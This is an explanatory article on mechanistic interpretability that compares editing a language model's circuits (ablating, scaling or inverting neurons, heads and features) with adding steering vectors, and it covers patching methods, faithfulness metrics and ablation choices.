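# Changing a language model's behaviour by switching its circuits on or off, compared with steering vectors

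## Model components, circuits and directions

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). People usually change its behaviour by rewording the prompt or training it further, but researchers can also alter its internal calculation directly, in two main ways. They can find the circuit, the small part of the network that carries out a behaviour, and switch it off, turn it down, amplify it or invert it. Or they can add a single direction, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state while it generates text.

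Both methods exploit the way transformers do their arithmetic. (The transformer is the standard architecture for language models.)

### From text to next-token scores

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a grammar test that includes the unfinished sentence "The athlete that the managers like". The correct next word is "does" rather than "do", because the verb must agree with the singular subject "athlete", not with the closer plural noun "managers".

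The model begins by looking up a list of numbers, a vector, for each token. This is the token's embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer contains an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any one token position,

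$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $r^{(0)}$ is the embedding and $a^{(i)}$ and $m^{(i)}$ are the outputs of the attention block and the MLP in layer $i$. The stream does no processing of its own; it is just a sum, and the layers communicate only through it. Whatever one layer adds stays there until a later layer adds something that cancels it.

After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The result is that token's logit, a raw score. A function called softmax exponentiates the logits and divides by their total, which gives probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, the logit is a sum too: the score for "does" is the embedding's share plus a share from every attention block and every MLP. (A normalisation step rescales the vector first, so strictly the shares hold up to a common factor.)

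These shares measure only direct effects, though. Later layers also take the stream as input, so removing an early contribution changes what they receive and therefore what they contribute. This causes much of the difficulty in switching components off.

An attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head assigns weights to the current token and the earlier ones, takes the weighted average of vectors computed from them, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head determines which tokens to draw on separately from what to copy. Heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information between positions, so in the athlete sentence some head or chain of heads has to carry the fact that the subject is singular to the last word. The block's output is exactly the sum of its heads'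 outputs, so removing or rescaling one head leaves the others in that block unchanged.

The MLP works on each position separately. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, wrote its output as a sum with one term per neuron:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

The dot product with $k_i$ measures how well the input matches the neuron's pattern, and the nonlinear function $f$ turns that match into an activation $m_i$. The neuron then adds $m_i$ times the vector $v_i$. Since $v_i$ is fixed after training, only $m_i$ varies with the text. Many newer models compute $m_i$ with an extra gating step, but the neuron still adds $m_i$ times $v_i$.

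For example, suppose the dot product of $v_i$ with the stored vector for "does" is 0.5. At an activation of 2, the neuron directly adds 1 to the logit of "does", which multiplies the odds of "does" by about 2.7 relative to any token whose logit the neuron doesn't change. Switching the neuron off sets its activation to 0, which removes the boost. Amplifying the activation to 4 makes the neuron add 2 to the logit, and inverting it to −2 makes the neuron subtract 1.

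Individual neurons are clearly more interpretable than chance would predict, but far from having one clean meaning each. Geva and colleagues had graduate students inspect the 30 tokens that each sampled $v_i$ raised most. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, one vector's top tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Overall, about 37% of the top tokens in GPT-2 fitted a recognisable concept, against 16% for random vectors.

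Some models also divide the MLP into many smaller MLPs, called experts, and route each token through only a few of them. Heads, neurons, whole MLP layers and experts are components, meaning units that researchers can alter separately.

### Features, autoencoders and transcoders

Many neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The paper attributed this to superposition, in which the network spreads a concept across many neurons, presumably to fit in more concepts than it has neurons. This is possible because a space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones.

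Many researchers therefore work with features instead. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, or sometimes a single unit, that tends to be active for one recognisable concept. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network. It takes a vector $h$ from one place in the model, converts it into a much longer list $z$ of non-negative numbers, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds $h$ from that list:

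$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ towards $h$ and keeps the number of active entries in $z$ small. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. $z$ is often at least 32 times as long as $h$, according to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. One feature in *circuit-tracer* appears to be active at the ends of plural subjects, which is the kind of information a model needs to choose between "do" and "does".

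A transcoder has the same design as a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. Because it approximates a step of the model's computation instead of describing a state, it makes it easier to trace how one feature produces another. Dunefsky (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least on par with sparse autoencoders for sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. A cross-layer transcoder also predicts a contribution to the output of every later MLP. Training a transcoder leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Transcoders can be large, and those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each.

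Neither tool reconstructs the model perfectly, and what it misses goes into an error term that nobody can label. Arora and colleagues add that learned features can themselves mix several meanings, and they question whether such tools are necessary. On the grammar test, about 200 ordinary MLP neurons in Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb when the other neurons were held at their average activation. Circuits with the same number of autoencoder features did no better. However, grammatical number is a well-defined behaviour, and a vaguer one may not correspond as clearly to individual neurons.

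### Circuits

The idea of a circuit also comes from Olah and colleagues. They treated the network as a graph whose nodes are neurons or directions and whose edges are the weights between them. A circuit is a subgraph. In a language model, the nodes are components, an edge means that one component's output influences another component, and the circuit is the subgraph that accounts for one behaviour. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, and let the circuit differ between prompts.

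Their example is a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Answering it takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. An automatic search found 257 neurons that seemed to contribute to the answer. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen number. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. Intervening on five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Intervening on the "state" group did not, which shows that a group can have a convincing label and a high score without controlling the answer.

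Rescaling just one neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the name of the state on more than half of 50 such questions.

### Observing and intervening

Researchers alter activations because recording which ones accompany a behaviour shows only correlation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. The activations at some layer might predict very well whether a model will refuse a request without producing the refusal, since an earlier layer might encode something else that drives both the activations and the refusal. To test whether the layer produces the refusal, a researcher has to overwrite its activations, leave the rest of the computation intact and see whether the refusal rate changes.

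Researchers usually read information from a layer with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal vectors as input. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a test by Elazar and colleagues (2021), who removed a property from the model's vectors and measured the effect on behaviour. They concluded that a probe's accuracy in detecting a property does not correlate with that property's importance to the task.

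*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models that handle images as well as text. Probes scored 0.999 or higher at every layer of both models. Intervening along a single direction worked in Chameleon-7B, but in BAGEL neither a single direction nor a larger set of directions had a selective effect.

A successful intervention shows only that changing these activations changes refusal under the test conditions. Joshi and colleagues stress that it does not show that these activations are *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the edit will work on a new kind of prompt.

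### Two levers

The first method, circuit intervention, changes chosen components of a model and leaves the others as they are. A researcher can multiply a component's output by a coefficient, or ablate the component by replacing its output with zero, its average or its value on another input. The approach grew out of the circuits work that Olah and colleagues began on vision models in 2020. They already used editing to test whether someone who claimed to understand a circuit could predict the effect of changing its weights. Elhage and colleagues extended this work to small transformers in 2021, and by mid-2024 sparse autoencoders were extracting features from models with billions of parameters (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Researchers also used components early on to control a model rather than explain it. In 2022, Geva and colleagues cut the toxicity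 of GPT-2's text by almost half by increasing the weight of just 10 neurons' contributions.

The second method adds a direction to the whole residual stream. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, called their version activation addition. In one example, they ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and multiplied the difference by a coefficient. They added the result to the stream at one layer while the model continued the prompt "I hate you because", and the model produced a declaration of love. Earlier researchers had found each steering vector by a slow numerical search, whereas activation addition needs only a pair of prompts. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, average the difference over many pairs of examples and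 add the result at every position after the user's prompt.

The terminology in this literature is loose. Arora and colleagues call rescaling neurons "steering", and Turner and colleagues count ablating attention heads as a kind of activation engineering. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "amplitude manipulation" from "vector arithmetic".

Multiplying a neuron's activation $m_i$ by $c$ changes the stream by $(c-1)\,m_i v_i$, so this edit, like a steering vector, adds a direction. The neuron's weights fix the direction $v_i$, and the size of the change depends on $m_i$, so rescaling does nothing on text where the neuron is inactive. A steering vector $s$ with coefficient $c$ adds $c\,s$ wherever the researcher applies it, whatever the text is about, and every later component receives the shifted stream.

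In theory, this makes the circuit intervention more precise, provided that the researcher has found the right components and later ones do not compensate for the change. Researchers can use a steering vector without identifying the circuit, but it may affect much else in the model's behaviour. When Turner and colleagues used one to make Meta's OPT model less toxic, the toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but a measure of disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8. Only experiments can show which method changes the intended behaviour, on which inputs, and with what side effects.

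## Finding the components that carry a behaviour

The usual way to find a circuit is to run the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, score each component by how much it contributes to the difference in output, keep the highest-scoring components, and check the result by ablation. Subject-verb agreement is a good example because there is always a clear right answer.

### Paired prompts and a metric

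The grammar test that Arora and colleagues used includes the pair "The parents" and "The parent". A competent model continues the first with "are" and the second with "is". Because the prompts are otherwise identical, the comparison removes anything the model computes the same way on both, such as the likelihood that a verb comes next, and leaves only the handling of grammatical number.

The choice of prompt pair therefore determines which behaviour the search finds a circuit for. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, gives an example from a much-studied task called indirect object identification. The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the right answer is "Mary". If the other prompt in the pair replaces a name with a random one, the search finds components that favour "Mary" over a random name, which isn't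 quite the same as finding the components that produce an indirect object.

The output also has to come down to a single number. Most of this work uses the logit difference,

$$m(x) = \text{logit}_{y}(x) - \text{logit}_{y'}(x)$$

where $y$ is the right verb for prompt $x$ and $y'$ is the right verb for its partner $x'$. On "The parents", this is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". A difference of 3 means that the model favours "are" by odds of about 20 to 1. A component that raises both verbs equally has no effect on it.

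### Activation patching

The most direct way to score a component is to transplant its activation from one run into the other, which researchers call activation patching. They run the model on "The parent" and store every activation. Then they run it on "The parents", but overwrite one component $n$ with its stored value and let the later layers recompute. If the component carried the information that the subject is plural, the preference for "are" shrinks. The score is the average drop over all pairs:

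$$c(n) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,m(x) - m(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x'))\,\big]$$

The score is positive if the component supports the right verb and negative if it works against that verb. The score also includes the component's effects through later layers, which its direct contribution to the logits leaves out.

Every component needs its own run, and even a small model has many. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 connections between the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, which has only 117 million parameters. The Llama model that Arora and colleagues studied has nearly 460,000 MLP neurons.

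### Cheaper estimates from gradients

Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a linear estimate. The gradient measures how fast the metric changes as an activation changes, so multiplying it by the difference between the two activations predicts the effect of a patch:

$$\hat{c}(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[(n(x)-n(x'))^\top \left.\frac{\partial m(x)}{\partial n}\right|_{n(x)}\right]$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass (the calculation that yields the gradients) score every component at once.

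The estimate is inaccurate where the model's response is not linear. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on "The parents" and 0 on "The parent", and the logit difference rises one for one with the activation up to 3 and then stays flat. Patching the neuron from 6 to 0 would lower the difference by 3, but the gradient at 6 is zero, so attribution patching gives the neuron a score of zero. Errors this large also occur in real models. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) found almost no correlation (0.006) between the estimates and true patching results for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on the indirect object task.

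Integrated gradients repairs this by averaging the gradient over $K$ points on the way from one activation to the other. For a single neuron $v$, with $\Delta v = v(x) - v(x')$, the estimate for one pair is

$$\hat{c}_{\text{IG}}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left.\frac{\partial m(x)}{\partial v}\right|_{v \,=\, v(x') + \frac{k}{K}\Delta v}$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. With enough steps the average is 0.5, and 6 × 0.5 gives the correct score of 3. This version needs more computation because it repeats the averaging for each layer.

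EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, is a cheaper variant that scores connections. (EAP stands for edge attribution patching.) It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts, so that the whole model moves from "The parent" to "The parents" in a few steps. The score of the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ is

$$\hat{c}(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial m\big(e' + \frac{k}{K}(e - e')\big)}{\partial h_v}$$

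where $e$ and $e'$ are the embeddings of the two prompts, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on them, and $h_v$ is the input to $v$. Five steps proved enough. On agreement in GPT-2 small, the version without integrated gradients produced circuits that failed completely until they contained 1,000 connections. It had underrated the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP, which the behaviour depends on. Oddly, EAP-IG's scores were not consistently closer to the true patching results. It did better at picking out the few dozen connections that mattered most, and that was what improved the circuits.

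RelP, short for relevance patching, gets by with one backward pass but changes how that pass treats the nonlinear steps. It holds the attention weights, the normalisation factor and the curved part of each neuron's activation function constant at their values for the current prompt, which makes these steps linear. Where two activations multiply each other, it halves the gradient to avoid counting the same effect twice. The score is then

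$$\hat{c}_{\text{RelP}}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m_{\text{lin}}(x)}{\partial v}$$

where $m_{\text{lin}}$ is the metric computed with those quantities frozen. Freezing the toy neuron's ceiling in the same way turns it into a multiplication by 0.5, because it reduced 6 to 3, and the score again comes out at 3. That is partly luck. If the activation on "The parent" were 2 instead of 0, a real patch would lower the logit difference by 1, but the frozen version would predict 4 × 0.5 = 2.

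The approximation works well in practice. For the same GPT-2 Large outputs where attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues got 0.956 with RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

Arora and colleagues also tried dropping the partner prompt and comparing each activation with zero. Circuits of MLP neurons were still smaller than the alternatives. This could matter a lot for behaviours messier than grammar, where nobody can write a partner prompt that differs in exactly one respect.

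### Faithfulness and completeness

The scores only give a ranking. The next step is to take the top $k$ components as a candidate circuit $C$ and test it on fresh prompts, in the original model and with real ablations. Arora and colleagues use two measures:

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

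Here $m(M)$ is the average logit difference of the intact model, $m(C)$ is its value when everything outside the circuit is ablated, $m(\overline{C})$ is its value when the circuit itself is ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ is its value when everything is ablated. The ideal faithfulness is 1 and the ideal completeness is 0, so, confusingly, a low completeness score is good. If the intact model's logit difference is 4, full ablation brings it to 0, the circuit alone gives 3.8, and the model without the circuit gives 0.2, then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

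For each of four sentence types, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of prompts to search for circuits and 40 other pairs to test them. The circuit of about 200 MLP neurons mentioned earlier, which was found with RelP, came close to the ideal on completeness as well as faithfulness. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to match it, and used ten backward passes where RelP used one.

Searching a different part of the MLP made an even bigger difference. Earlier comparisons often used "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the MLP's output vector. Arora and colleagues instead searched the activations inside the MLP and found circuits about 100 times smaller. They hypothesise that the nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which encourages training to align useful distinctions with individual neurons. This doesn't apply to the output vector, where each coordinate mixes contributions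 from every neuron in the layer. To change a behaviour by editing few components, it is therefore better to edit the activations inside the MLP than its output.

The 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism. In this test "everything" covers only the MLP neurons. The attention heads keep running, and they have to carry the subject's number to the verb. The circuit is also not small when measured by connections. Among the top 1,000 neurons, about 100,000 connections had to survive pruning for faithfulness to exceed 80%.

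### Keeping a behaviour and stopping it

A set of components can be enough to produce a behaviour even though removing that set doesn't stop it. Suppose two heads both copy the subject's number to the verb, and either is enough by itself. A circuit that contains just one of them is perfectly faithful, but if someone switches that head off, the other still copies the number, and the model still chooses "are" for a plural subject. A search for the smallest faithful circuit will discard the spare head as redundant.

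Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compare such cases to logic gates in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. The two heads form an OR gate. In an AND gate, a later component responds only if all its inputs are present, and in what they call an ADDER gate, the inputs add up.

Activation patching as described above tends to miss OR gates. It starts from an intact run and corrupts one component at a time, which is called noising. Corrupting one head in an OR pair changes nothing because the other still works, so both heads score near zero. Denoising instead starts from the run on the partner prompt and restores one activation from the original run. Restoring either head in an OR pair brings back the behaviour, so denoising finds both. However, it misses AND gates, because restoring only one of the two inputs has no effect.

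| How the components combine | Smallest set that keeps the behaviour | Smallest set that stops it | Search that can find every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: all are necessary | All of them | Any one | Noising |
| OR: any one is enough | Any one | All of them | Denoising |
| ADDER: contributions sum | All of them | All of them | Either |

Steering by deactivation requires finding a set of components whose removal stops the behaviour. This set may include backups that a faithful circuit leaves out, and it may omit most inputs to an AND gate, because switching off one is enough. An OR gate stays active until all its inputs are switched off, but most circuit-finding methods use noising, which doesn't find them all. According to Chen and colleagues, greedy searches and learned edge masks recover part of an OR gate, and noising with gradient estimates recovers none of it.

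Chen and colleagues then ran both kinds of search on GPT-2 small and combined the results. With the same number of connections, removing the combined circuits damaged the behaviour more than removing circuits found by noising alone, and faithfulness was about the same. In the indirect object task, the OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, as one would expect of backups. Real networks only approximate logic gates, and GPT-2 small is a small, old model, but the basic problem affects any noising search that tests components one at a time.

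The 200-neuron agreement circuit passes the relevant test, since its completeness is near 0. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, measured something similar in Pythia-1b, an open model with a billion parameters. They write $G$ for the model's average preference for the right verb, as a difference of log probabilities, and define

$$\text{Necessity}(C) = \frac{G - G_{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G}, \qquad \text{Sufficiency}(C) = \frac{G - G_{C \leftarrow x'}}{G - G'}$$

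where $G'$ is the preference for the same verb on the partner prompt. Necessity is 1 if replacing the circuit's activations with their averages wipes out the preference. Sufficiency is 1 if transplanting the circuit's activations from the partner prompt changes the verb as thoroughly as changing the subject would. This differs from faithfulness, because the rest of the model stays intact.

Yao and colleagues found that 18 neurons and one attention head carried most of the agreement signal. The same circuit worked on other sentence structures and on ordinary text from Wikipedia. They also found that the model learned agreement within the first 2% of training steps, but the circuit kept changing after that. Two heads controlled the behaviour early on, and a different head controlled it later. So further training could presumably make a list of components to switch off out of date, even if the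 model's behaviour looked the same.

None of these measures shows what else the components do. A set of neurons could score perfectly on agreement and also be vital to some unrelated task.

### Neurons or learned features

Researchers disagree about which units to search over. One argument for learned features is that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Hanna and colleagues, who built *circuit-tracer*, add that neuron activations are often non-zero, so it is hard to tell when a neuron is really active.

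Experimental evidence also suggests that features would make much better switches than neurons. Following earlier work by Marks and colleagues, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for agreement circuits in Pythia-70M. About 100 autoencoder features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. Removing a few features could wreck performance, while doing similar damage required removing hundreds of neurons.

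However, Arora and colleagues argue that this line of work used a weak baseline, because it took its neurons from the MLP's output. When they used the activations inside the MLP and scored them with RelP, the advantage of features over neurons disappeared. Their model was also more than 100 times the size of Pythia-70M, at 8 billion parameters.

Feature circuits also depend on the autoencoder's error term, the part of the activation it fails to reconstruct. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that performance collapsed when they removed this error from the residual stream. Some of the behaviour therefore depends on a term that offers no obvious place to intervene. Transcoder circuits treat the attention pattern as fixed, so they often miss the features that determine where heads attend.

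Mueller and colleagues tested features on a different task, locating one specific piece of information inside a hidden vector, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. They transplanted the part of the vector thought to carry this information from one prompt to another and checked whether the output changed as predicted. In Llama 3.1, averaged over layers, it did so 74% of the time for directions learned from labelled examples, 69% for plain coordinates of the vector and 55% for autoencoder features. On two-digit addition in Google's Gemma 2, the three methods scored about the same. The coordinates are not MLP neurons, so the result doesn't prove that neurons are better, but it is evidence against the assumption that an autoencoder must improve on the model's own units.

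In November 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues), a study of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that routes tokens through experts. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on every forward pass, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons. In a fairly easy test, a judge model used a description to tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers replaced the neuron's strong activations with values simulated from the description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it.

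In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and rejects superposition, the explanation that first turned the field towards features. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper that attributed the cat-and-car neuron to superposition, and now thinks that its interpretation of the evidence was wrong. Cammarata argues that the neurons in that image classifier looked incoherent because its architecture was flawed and the tools for inspecting it were weak. With ordinary architectural improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Cammarata offers the essay as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on where one draws the line between one job and two.

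When editing a model, it matters more that changing a few units changes the behaviour and little else than that the units are readable. Changing a few neurons now changes the behaviour as well as changing a few features does, at least for agreement. Neurons also don't require training and running a second network, so it makes sense to try them first.

### How far to trust the scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that a circuit's faithfulness score could depend heavily on how researchers did the ablation. They tested the best-known circuit in the field, which identifies indirect objects in GPT-2. Its discoverers had reported 87% faithfulness after replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with an average. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole heads, the typical score rose well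 above 100%. Ablating at every token position lowered the score, as did using activations from another prompt instead of averages. Some procedures gave scores below zero. The score also depended on whether they averaged the logit differences before or after calculating the percentage.

Some of this variation is reasonable because the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with their average over many agreement prompts preserves whatever the prompts have in common, including the signal that a verb comes next. Setting the activations to zero removes that signal too. A circuit that still performs the task when everything outside it is set to zero must therefore include components that supply the signal, which a circuit tested with averages can leave out. Which circuit is correct depends on whether researchers count predicting that a verb comes next as part of the behaviour.

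The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, MIB for short, was an attempt to impose some order. Mueller and colleagues fixed the prompt pairs, the metric and the ablation, and measured faithfulness $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. They summarised the results in two numbers, where $k$ is the fraction of connections in the circuit $C_k$:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

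A method scores higher on the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) when it finds components that promote the behaviour, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit departs from the full model in either direction, so 0 is best. To do well on CMD, a method must also find the components that oppose the behaviour. CPR is more relevant for someone looking for components to switch off.

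EAP-IG did best on average. On the indirect object task, its CMD was 0.04 or lower in all four models, against about 0.7 for random circuits. On the harder science questions, it was 0.22 in Llama 3.1. Exact patching of every connection, which the gradient methods only approximate, was not always better. Its CMD was 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.49 on a small Qwen model, where EAP-IG scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is so slow, but they also note that testing each connection alone may not predict what happens when many are removed at once. Arora and colleagues later reported that RelP beat the other attribution methods on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) used the same two metrics to compare new methods, so at least some researchers in the field now use a common test.

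A common test makes methods comparable, but the worse circuit can still score better on it. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits on faithfulness and on performance on new prompts. In most tasks, performance meant how often a circuit gave the same answer as the intact model. Among circuits that four automatic methods had found in pretrained models, the one that did worse on new prompts scored better on faithfulness in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

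They also made pairs by editing known circuits, which let them test the measure without a search method. On a task where the model has to complete a date range with a later year, the error rate was 4.4% when they ablated with activations from other prompts and 53.4% when they ablated with zeros. In the pairs that zero ablation got wrong, the circuit it rated higher produced a valid later year about 26 percentage points less often than the other.

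Geng and colleagues attribute much of the problem to what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside the circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit can score well because it works well on unusual inputs. When they restored some of the normal signals in 100 selected cases, this corrected the ranking in 96. However, their standard for which circuit is better isn't neutral, because it also comes from runs with most of the model ablated.

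This problem probably matters less for deactivation than for explanation. A faithfulness test disables nearly the whole model and keeps only the circuit. A necessity test disables only the circuit, as deactivation does, so its conditions are almost the same as those of the intended edit. Its result still depends on the replacement value, so a researcher who plans to set 200 neurons to zero should run the test with zeros, not averages.

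## Switching components off, scaling them and inverting them

Setting a neuron to zero is only one way to switch it off. Researchers can also turn a component up, reverse it, hold it at a fixed level or cut one of its connections. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 2 over some reference text and is 3 on one prompt. The table shows the result of each edit on a prompt where the activation would have been 6 and on a prompt where it would have been 0.

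| Edit | New activation | Was 6, becomes | Was 0, becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[n(x')]$ | 2 | 2 |
| Resample ablation | $n(x')$ for another prompt $x'$ | 3 | 3 |
| Scaling by $c = 2$ | $c\,n(x)$ | 12 | 0 |
| Sign inversion ($c = -1$) | $-n(x)$ | −6 | 0 |
| Clamping to $q = 10$ | $q$ | 10 | 10 |

Mean ablation turns the silent neuron on slightly, even though researchers use it to switch components off. The same edits work on heads, whole MLP layers and experts, whose outputs are vectors instead of single numbers.

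### What replaces the missing activation

Zero ablation assumes that zero is a neutral value, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect this. Suppose a head adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt. Later layers were trained with that vector present, so removing it disturbs them even if the head carried no information about the prompt. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), which cut models down to the parts that one task needs, gives a similar explanation for why setting a component's output to zero does more damage than replacing it with its average. Zeroing an irrelevant component can disrupt later components that matter. The cut-down model had to keep more components to perform well when the removed ones were set to zero than when they were replaced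 with averages.

Mean ablation keeps that constant part, but it relies on a sensible choice of reference text and on later layers being able to handle the average. They may not be able to, because the average can be a value that the component never takes in normal use. For example, a neuron that is at 6 on half of all prompts and −6 on the other half has an average of 0.

Resample ablation avoids this problem because the component produced the replacement value on another prompt. However, the value also contains information about that prompt. Putting a head's output for "The parent" into a run on "The parents" removes the information that the subject is plural and adds the information that it is singular.

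Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Spoofing can make the model treat the prompt as a different prompt, or it can create a combination of signals that never occurred in training, which confuses later layers. Zeros and averages can also spoof. To measure how much, Li and Janson used gradient descent to find the constant that does the least damage:

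$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x \mid n \leftarrow a),\, M(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(x \mid n \leftarrow a)$ is the model's output when component $n$ is set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far this is from the intact model's output. Setting the component to any constant deletes all of its information about the prompt. So if setting it to zero does more damage than setting it to $a^*$, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

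On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, replacing a component's output with the best constant did only 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, for the median attention head or MLP layer. It did 33% as much damage as using the component's average value and 18% as much as using its value from a random prompt. So for a typical component, most of the damage from zero ablation came from the zero itself. The choice of replacement value also affected which components looked important. The ranking from zero ablation had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking from patching in values from a carefully matched prompt, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for the best constant.

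A large drop after zero ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component carries a behaviour. Using zeros to disable a behaviour probably also causes unnecessary side effects. It might be better to use the constant that does the least damage on ordinary text, since only damage to the target behaviour is intended. An easier precaution is to repeat the experiment with a different replacement, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* did when it reran its main zero-ablation tests with averages.

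### Scaling, inverting and clamping

Scaling multiplies a component's output by a coefficient $c$. A coefficient of 0 is zero ablation, a value between 0 and 1 weakens the output, a value above 1 amplifies it, and a negative value inverts it. Scaling assumes that the component already writes in a useful direction and only the amount is wrong. Large coefficients also assume that later layers still work properly when activations are several times larger than usual.

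Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, tested how much scaling can do by itself. One of their prompts asserts that the capital of Germany is Paris and then asks for the capital of Germany. The model has to choose between Berlin and Paris. They gave each location in the model its own coefficient,

$$c_j = 1 + \beta g_j$$

where $g_j$ is a number that training sets for location $j$, and $\beta$ is a dial that all locations share. At $\beta = 0$ nothing changes. Training adjusted the $g_j$ so that the model would prefer the correct answer at $\beta = 1$ and the wrong one at $\beta = -1$. If $g_j$ is 2, for example, the first setting triples the output at that location and the second inverts it. Training also penalised changes to the probabilities of unrelated tokens, and it penalised large values of $g_j$, which pushes most of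 them towards zero.

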